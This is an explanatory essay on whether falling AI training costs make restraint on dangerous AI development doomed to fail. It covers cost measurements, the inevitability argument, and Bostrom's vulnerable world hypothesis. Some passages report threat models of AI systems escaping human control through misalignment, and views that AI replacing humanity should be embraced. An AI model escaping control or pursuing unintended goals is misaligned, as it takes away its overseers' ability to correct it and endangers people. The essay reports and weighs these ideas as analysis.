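# Falling costs of AI capability and whether restraint can last

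## Why cheaper AI is said to make restraint fail

The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance falls over time. For example, researchers test image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The lowest cost of training a program to classify those photographs with 93% accuracy fell from $1,112.6 in 2017 to $4.6 in 2021, a reduction of more than 99%, according to Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022).

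These price declines matter for AI policy because many proposals for handling dangerous AI depend on restraint, which means deliberately not building, or delaying, AI systems above some level of capability, whether by law, treaty, agreement or norm. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic and writes on AI risk in his own name, calls this "capability restraint". His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* counts it as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with progress in safety techniques and the evaluation of risks. While a dangerous system costs billions of dollars, only a few firms and governments can build one, so an agreement has to bind only them. If the same system later costs as much as a car, an agreement has to bind almost everyone. Some writers conclude that any restraint must eventually fail, and a smaller number conclude that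 AI will inevitably replace humanity.

### What gets cheaper and what gets more expensive

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs score well on a very large set of examples or tasks. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more computation each time someone uses it, though far less for a single answer than training took. Researchers call the computation used for either one "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

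Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps from money to performance. A developer first buys computation, and the amount each dollar buys is called price-performance. The developer then uses that computation to train a model, whose performance also depends on the quality of the methods. Improvement in those methods, known as algorithmic progress, lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Because both functions improve with time, the effects of these improvements multiply.

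The ImageNet case shows the multiplication at work. Pilz and his co-authors report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. They also cite an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed for image classification at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years the hardware trend alone would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend alone by a factor of about 40. Together they give roughly 160, the same order of magnitude as the 240-fold drop from $1,112.6 to $4.6. Most of the saving in this example, then, came from better methods and not from better chips. (Language models have their own rates, which the section on measurements covers.)

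Developers have spent more each year even as prices have fallen, so AI development as a whole has not become cheaper. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date, has become far more expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, several times faster than chips improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the dollar cost of training compute grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to July 2022, or about threefold annually.

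The price of the best available AI system rises each year, while the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that price. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the same research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz call the growing access to a fixed capability the "access effect". They expect that after a large investor first develops a capability, only a short "critical period" will usually pass before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it.

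People can also get a model without paying to train it. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Theft of the parameters can have the same effect. The argument about inevitability does not depend on leaks or publication, though, because it starts from the access effect, which would continue even if every leading developer kept its models secret.

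### The argument in steps

Different writers supply different parts of the reasoning. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The cost of building an AI system with a given dangerous capability falls year after year.
2. As the cost falls, the number of actors able to build such a system rises, from a few companies and states to many companies and states, and perhaps to small groups.
3. Each of these actors has some chance of building it, whether from ambition, malice, carelessness or a sincere belief that it is safe.
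4. No restraint can hold against all of them for ever.
5. So, sooner or later, someone builds it.

Some people add one or both of two further steps.

6. Since restraint will fail, restraint now is pointless.
7. Humanity should accept AI succession, its own replacement by AI as the beings that control the future.

Arithmetic connects the chance in step 3 with the conclusion in step 5. Suppose that each of *n* actors has the same independent chance *p* of building the system in a given year. The chance that nobody does so that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To use invented numbers, if *p* is one in a thousand and ten actors have the means, restraint has a 99% chance of lasting the year. With a thousand actors, the chance is 37%. It is also 37% for ten actors over a hundred years. The chance that restraint fails in a given year, if it has held until then, is its hazard rate. Restraint has some chance of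 lasting for ever only if the hazard rate shrinks fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. People who accept the argument expect the rate to rise, since falling costs keep adding actors.

People who make this argument expect costs to keep falling even during a period of restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes this worry about a six-month pause on training. Such a pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but chips would keep improving at their usual pace. When the pause ended, every company could use the accumulated gains at once. A longer pause on the same terms would leave more cheap computing power available at its end.

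The argument also needs a reason to call the capability "dangerous" in its first step, since cheap access to a harmless capability threatens nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, discussed in the next section, is the best-known general account of why some technologies might be ruinous once many people can use them.

### Who holds which part of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to stating the first five steps in full. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he lists reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips "are everywhere" and researchers constantly improve and publish algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Over time,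 he writes, "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power" gain the same ability. In his view, joint restraint by all the powerful actors "just delays this time limit". He allows one exception, a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky regards succession by the AI systems he expects as the death of everyone, and he does not recommend giving up. He treats the falling cost of AI as a deadline. In his view, researchers must learn to make a powerful AI system safe before too many others can build an unsafe one, and whoever succeeds must then use that system to stop the others from building theirs.

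The most direct recent statement that resistance cannot work comes from Mechanize, a startup whose business is automating jobs. Fortune reported at its founding that its three principals came from Epoch AI, the research organization behind the figures on training cost above. Two of them, Besiroglu and Erdil, also made the estimate of algorithmic progress that helps to explain the ImageNet example. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) bases its case for inevitability on two claims and hardly mentions cost curves. The first claim is that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order, soon after their prerequisites exist, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. The second is that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. The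 paper brings up computing cost once, to illustrate the fixed order. It estimates that enough compute to train a model of GPT-4's level first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

Barnett and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. They call the full automation of human labor inevitable, but say nothing about AI systems replacing humans as the rulers of the future. They also concede that, for transformative technology in general, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", while forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities". They oppose delay mainly because they expect automation to bring great benefits, including medical cures, and want those sooner. A reader who feared the outcome could therefore accept their whole account of inevitability and still favor delay.

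Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial, error and reward), argues for succession. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gave four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view that could settle how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He gave the same reasons at a conference in September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

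Sutton's argument relies on the lack of global consensus, which means that nobody can stop all the researchers, where Yudkowsky's relies on cheap access. Falling cost is not among Sutton's premises. His fourth premise, that power passes to the dangerous system, goes beyond the five steps above, which end with someone building it. His conclusion also allows for the successors to be technologically enhanced humans, a milder prospect than replacement by machines alone.

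Sutton's views on how people should respond vary. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that people should try to make the future good while recognizing the limits of their control. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves more directly from inevitability to acceptance, calling AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's history and adding, "in which case it should be embraced". He also warns there against centralized control based on fear, so he does not see the missing consensus as a problem that governments should fix.

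People claim that restraint is pointless more often in conversation than in print. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who thinks that slowing AI deserves serious consideration, collected objections she had heard to the idea. One was that "for all your efforts you'll probably just die a few years later". Another asked whether humanity was supposed to go without powerful AI until the sun swallowed the Earth. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people who raise such objections assume that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She thinks this is mistaken and replies that delay has value of its own, which a later section discusses.

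### How long, and for what purpose

People who argue over whether restraint "works" often have different lengths of time in mind. Yudkowsky's two-year gap between the leader and its followers, like most proposals for a pause, is on the scale of years. Over decades, treaties age, governments change and chips improve many times over. Sutton thinks superintelligent agents are several decades away, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. "For ever" suggests centuries. The Mechanize founders move between these scales when they discuss human cloning. They admit that it looks like a case of successful restraint, but discount it because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would need many decades, if not centuries, to bring a competitive advantage.

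Restraint can also serve three different aims.

- **Permanent prevention.** The dangerous system never comes into existence. This requires restraint to hold over centuries and beyond, and step 4 of the argument denies that it can.
- **Delay until safe.** Developers hold off until they know how to build the system without disaster. Grace's definition of slowing AI includes a halt to some kinds of work "until strong confidence in its safety is possible". Restraint then has to last as long as the safety research takes, which could be years or decades. Grace adds that for a system dangerous by its nature the halt might become permanent.
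- **Keeping the option to stop.** Governments prepare the means to halt development and decide later whether to use them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a proposal of this type. Its authors think that the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, and that preparation would make a slowdown more effective and less costly. What has to last in this case is the ability to intervene, even through years in which nobody does.

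A treaty that collapsed after thirty years would have failed as permanent prevention, but it would have been a long enough delay if the safety research took twenty years. The sections below therefore cover both which step of the argument each kind of evidence tests and what length of restraint it applies to.

| Step | What it turns on | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost falls | How fast costs have fallen, and whether the decline must end | Measurements of how fast AI capability gets cheaper; Physical and economic limits on further cost decline |
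| 2. More actors can build | Whether cheaper training really widens access to dangerous capability | Economic models of who gains access as costs fall |
| 3. Each has some chance of building | How varied people's motives are, and whether a norm can remove the wish to build | The vulnerable world thought experiment; Taboos in history and in survey experiments |
| 4. No restraint holds for ever | What enforcement demands, how past controls fared, and who would need to hold power | Treaty and verification designs, and how long they could hold; The historical record of controls on technologies that became cheaper; Whether lasting restraint needs concentrated power |
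| 5. Someone builds it | Whether the first four steps together support "sooner or later" | What the evidence supports about lasting restraint |
| 6. Restraint now is pointless | What a temporary delay is worth | Whether restraint that will fail one day is worth having |
| 7. Succession should be accepted | Whether inevitability, if established, would give a reason for acceptance | What the evidence supports about lasting restraint |

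## The vulnerable world thought experiment

The argument that restraint must fail assumes that someone will build a dangerous system once enough people can, and that one such system is enough to cause a disaster. The best-known case for both assumptions, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), concerns technology in general. Bostrom asks what would happen to civilization if someone invented a technology that was both ruinous and easy to use.

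### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that destroys, "invariably or by default", the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

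Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact in the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that someone could make a bomb by correctly arranging some glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and considers Szilard's options in it.

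Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Telling colleagues why they should stop publishing spreads the idea, but few will stop without a reason. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the dismissed physicists wonder why, some work it out, and a few tell their friends or publish. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. The government could try to remove the ingredients, but it cannot find every battery and shard of glass, and no economy can do without metal. After the first explosions, people flee the cities, while the authorities raid homes, pay informants and perhaps execute anyone caught with forbidden materials.

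Bostrom calls that the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb, but the knowledge survives, so whoever rebuilds faces the same threat.

In this scenario, as in the argument about cheap AI, the risk grows with the number of independent actors, and Bostrom points out that they need not be malicious. When well-meaning people disagree about whether to publish something, the one who most overrates the benefits will publish it, whatever the rest decide. Bostrom and two colleagues had earlier named this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

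### What the hypothesis states

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more precisely: if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features and finds all of them in the present world.

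- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between countries, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
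- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He reckons that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and a catastrophe well short of extinction might be.

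"Easy nukes" makes the conditional believable. If anyone can make a city-destroying weapon from household materials, some people want to use one and the police cannot stop them, then widespread destruction follows almost automatically. But the story is not evidence that such a weapon is possible, and nobody can make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery. It also gives no way to predict when a black ball would appear. Bostrom does not claim otherwise, and he calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

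The word "unless" distinguishes Bostrom's hypothesis from the argument for inevitability. According to Step 4 of that argument, no restraint can last forever. Bostrom's hypothesis implies only that a vulnerable world will probably suffer disaster while policing and international cooperation stay as weak as they are, and he explicitly says it does not mean civilization is doomed.

He also describes a period of vulnerability, which begins with a dangerous discovery and ends if people develop affordable protection against it. If no protection is possible, the period continues unless there is a technological collapse. How long restraint has to last therefore depends on the technology. For AI, a reliable method of making powerful systems safe might end the period if everyone able to build such systems adopted it.

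### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage they could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be enough to cause devastation, which Bostrom would expect within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

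In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and ordinary, non-fanatical reasons to use them. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and the other would have been destroyed, so fear of being second could have started a war that neither side wanted. In the actual later Cold War, each superpower expected the other's submarines to survive an attack and retaliate, so neither had much to gain by attacking first.

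In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many weak actors each do a little harm for a little gain. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or power company could devastate civilization, but each would have a reason to keep burning fuel.

The remaining kind, Type-0, is an accident. The people in charge judge a technology worth using, and would do so even if they coordinated perfectly, but they are disastrously wrong. Bostrom illustrates it with "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can contain mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield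 of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation from the fallout, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). In 1945, Manhattan Project scientists had relied on a calculation that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in this one.

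### The kinds that cheap AI could produce

Falling AI costs lead most directly to a Type-1 vulnerability. If an AI system can help its user make a weapon of mass destruction, every drop in price increases the number of people who might use it that way. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen considers this the fundamental danger. He argues that debating whether artificial superintelligence would escape human control distracts from the "raw power" it would confer and from how it would lower the barriers to dangerous technologies.

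An AI system that did escape control would fit Bostrom's scheme less neatly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a conditional claim similar to his, that if AI capabilities keep growing and people give advanced systems broad permissions in high-stakes work, society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a system has, or can get, the abilities and access it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalysts are misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and malfunction.

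With either catalyst, a company or hobbyist with ordinary motives could cause the disaster, so the chance per actor in step 3 would presumably be far higher than the share of people willing to blow up a city. Bostrom allows for this in a note that treats Type-0 as the limit of Type-1, where no ill-intentioned people are required. Falling costs would bring a rush of less careful developers, and he observes that the first developer's caution helps little in that case.

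The AI example that Bostrom develops is a race, which he classes as Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a superintelligent system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Two rich companies can be in such a race while the technology is still enormously expensive. Cheaper development adds competitors and can shorten the leader's advantage, but the race can start without it, so restraint could fail long before small groups can afford anything dangerous. Mechanize's founders describe similar incentives when they claim that nobody forgoes overwhelming economic or military advantages.

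Cheap AI might also create a Type-2b vulnerability if millions of users each profited from doing something slightly harmful. Bostrom gives no AI example of this type.

### Why he doubts restriction and better motives

Bostrom lists four ways to keep a vulnerable world from catastrophe. People could restrict technological development, change human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing or establish effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two.

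Stopping all technological development would mean stopping inventive work everywhere on Earth. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favor giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could let a country enrich uranium with less energy and in a smaller plant. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. He argues that the order and timing of inventions matter even if people will eventually build everything that can be built.

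Bostrom's case against halting all invention does not apply to restraint on advanced AI, which would be a selective restriction like the one on laser enrichment. But he thinks selective restriction may only buy time, because delay does not remove the vulnerability if a dangerous technology remains much easier to develop than any protection against it.

Changing people's motives would have to work almost perfectly against a Type-1 vulnerability, since one remaining fanatic might be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. As an invented example, suppose that devastating civilization with a new weapon would take between one and ten thousand willing people, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old total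 and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are four such ranges, so this happens in roughly 7.5% of cases.

The prospects for restraint are better when few actors have access. A black-ball technology might require specialized equipment and training for some years, and laboratories could screen the people who use it. In a "safe first strike" world, it would help a great deal if even a few powerful states regarded each other the way Finland and Sweden do. Only a few actors have the most capable AI systems at first, so screening developers or improving relations between the leading states would do more good in those early years than after the technology had spread.

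Type-2b vulnerabilities are harder to treat this way, because nearly everyone is tempted. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% could be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half of them, the change would avert disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

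He also considers controlling the materials a technology requires, which has worked for real nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shows how important this control is. The weapon designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb able to bring down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosives and a few items from a hardware store. A finished weapon isn't especially expensive for its power either. Nielsen puts the cost of the American B83 bomb at about $8,000 per kiloton of yield in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. The main obstacle is obtaining plutonium, whereas in "easy nukes" everyone already has the materials. Advanced AI chips may be a similar obstacle for as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of them, and the treaty designs discussed later depend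 on this.

### The high-tech panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. A Type-1 vulnerability mainly requires policing, while a Type-2a vulnerability requires governance, because a state that perfectly controls its own citizens can still launch a first strike. Some cases require both. If one person anywhere could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others, and something would have to compel it to act.

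Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with what he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a type of prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and forward anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Other AI programs and human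 overseers watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The system would be affordable at $140 per person, but he does not claim that anyone could have built it for that when he wrote. He expects the cost to fall because cameras, data storage, computing and AI analysis are all getting cheaper.

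Cheaper computation therefore helps the police as well as the people they are trying to stop, but the argument for inevitability leaves out the help to the police. It is uncertain how much cheaper computation would help them against AI development. Bostrom notes that surveillance works only if observers can tell forbidden acts from permitted ones. Someone assembling a bomb looks unusual, whereas a programmer training a dangerous model may look much like one training a harmless model.

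He also argues that states might have to build the system before they knew they needed it. Installing it would take years, but a blog post could turn a laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. States could build it and leave it mostly switched off. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe call this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accept that it carries a risk even if nobody activates the system. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use of it. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

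He also warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who knew they were always being recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress permanently. He says he gave the surveillance device an Orwellian name to remind readers of its possible uses.

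Many readers nevertheless take the panopticon for a recommendation. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains of this, but understates Bostrom's claim by saying that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of an extremely lethal biological technology. Bostrom holds that general protection against unknown black balls would require far stronger policing and far stronger global governance, and that this is a considerable reason to want both. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he leaves open whether it outweighs the dangers, offering "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. His practical suggestions are much milder, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone else.

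### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that people often warn that guns, germs, hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that an individual working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' killing power in 2018. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

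One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to develop, and the same is true of anyone who steals an AI model's parameters. A more general answer is that a black ball would be a sudden break in the trend, so steady figures beforehand would give little warning. In the "easy nukes" world, a chart of how many people one person could kill would have looked unremarkable until Szilard's discovery. Nielsen recalls that William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

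This answer defends Bostrom's hypothesis better than it defends the argument from falling AI costs. People who make that argument predict that more and more people will gain access to something dangerous. Data should show both the wider access and the danger, but cost figures measure only the access.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make a bad guide to policy. For any unlikely disaster that calls for more government, someone can name an equally unlikely one that government would cause, and it is hard to weigh the two. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance without looking for new dangers. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides, because he thinks people already know them well. That is a fair limit for one paper, but it means nobody can settle the case for a panopticon from his paper alone.

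Another objection is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened. Nielsen discusses a version of this argument using ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. If ordinary water could do that, some of it would presumably have done so by chance during the Earth's history. Nielsen answers that water molecules have so many possible arrangements that almost none of them have arisen by chance, but someone who understood water well could search directly for the dangerous one.

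Nielsen adds an example of a world whose inhabitants would have no reason to suspect danger. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating, nobody would ever have seen a fire. A chemist who produced some oxygen and an intense spark might ignite the sand, and the fire would spread as the burning magnesium drew more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but if it works, the inhabitants are safe because they don't know how to start a fire.

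Nielsen does not conclude from this that the hypothesis is true. He thinks nobody can test it in the usual way because it concerns all possible future technologies, though knowledge of fires, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that a capability that would make ruin nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely ever to appear, even with weak policing and governance. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly view as obvious and never argue for it.

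Bostrom suggests that there are so many possible inventions that people will never discover most of them. He also writes that if the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". That holds if people can empty the urn, but if it is too large to empty, a black ball could stay in it forever. The loose version of the hypothesis could then be true while the precise version was false.

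In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects the idea that humanity draws inventions blindly. He argues that each technology grows out of earlier ones in steps that people can trace. Researchers could therefore map which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, find the black balls in advance and steer away from them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to its owner but routine to a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. He thinks it makes more sense to guide research at its source than to wait for a dangerous invention and then police its users.

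Ćirković anticipates the objection that the map would be impossibly complex. He responds with famous misjudgments, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but concedes that they do not prove mapping is feasible. They may even weaken his case, since Comte was a learned man who could not foresee what science would make possible, and the people drawing the map would need that foresight.

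His argument about motives is stronger. He argues that the size of the apocalyptic residual isn't fixed, and that oppressive surveillance could radicalize people and so create some of the enemies it was meant to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which illustrates how this could happen but doesn't show how common it is.

Bostrom had already modified the metaphor before Ćirković wrote. In a later passage of his paper, the balls have textures that hint at their color, elastic bands tie some of them together, and a crowd of prospectors reaches in at once, hoping for gold and glory. The crowd makes steering difficult, because a map can show people which balls to leave alone but does not make them do so. Many researchers already believe that superintelligence could be a black ball, and several companies are trying to build it anyway.

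## Measurements of how fast AI capability gets cheaper

Nobody has directly measured how fast dangerous AI capabilities get cheaper to build, although the argument that restraint must fail starts from this fall in cost. Researchers instead track the cost of reaching a fixed score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, mostly in mathematics, science, coding and text prediction. Their estimates of yearly improvement range from 9% to 900-fold, partly because some measure what it takes to train a model and others measure what it costs to use one.

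### What a dollar of hardware buys

Researchers disagree least about hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI cites Epoch AI data in which the price-performance of AI chips improves by around 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as much computation after a little over two and a half years, and about 14 times as much after ten. Pilz and colleagues reported a slightly faster rate for 2006 to 2021, with price-performance doubling every two years.

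### The compute needed to train a model

A common estimate for language models is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next piece of text in a few standard collections.

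Their method starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error *L* shrinks as developers add parameters (*N*) and training text (*D*):

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. To account for better methods, the researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more each year. A model from year *Y* performs as if it had *N* · exp(α′(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters, where *Y*₀ is a reference year, and the effective amount of text grows the same way. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so adding the two growth rates gives a single rate for effective compute.

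In the version that best predicted results for models left out of the fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as training a model to reason step by step.

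Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of size and methods by comparing models of different sizes that a single developer had trained in the same way. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model's predicted score is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* here is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%.

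The paper then relates capability *C* to training compute *F* by *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. The slope *k* is how much capability rises per unit increase in log *F*, and *b* rises as methods improve. Across three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with four models in each, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

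The uncertainty ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50, and most of it comes from *k*. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold yearly gain, because extra compute improved them less, so more of the progress elsewhere is attributed to better methods. The two older generations imply 5-fold and 4-fold gains. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

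Estimates are higher when they measure how much less compute a follower needs to match a capability that a leader already has. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team put this "catch-up" progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold as the range of estimates for the yearly fall in compute. A follower has advantages that the leader lacked, such as being able to train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 calculation because the follower's training compute does not include the compute spent on the stronger model.

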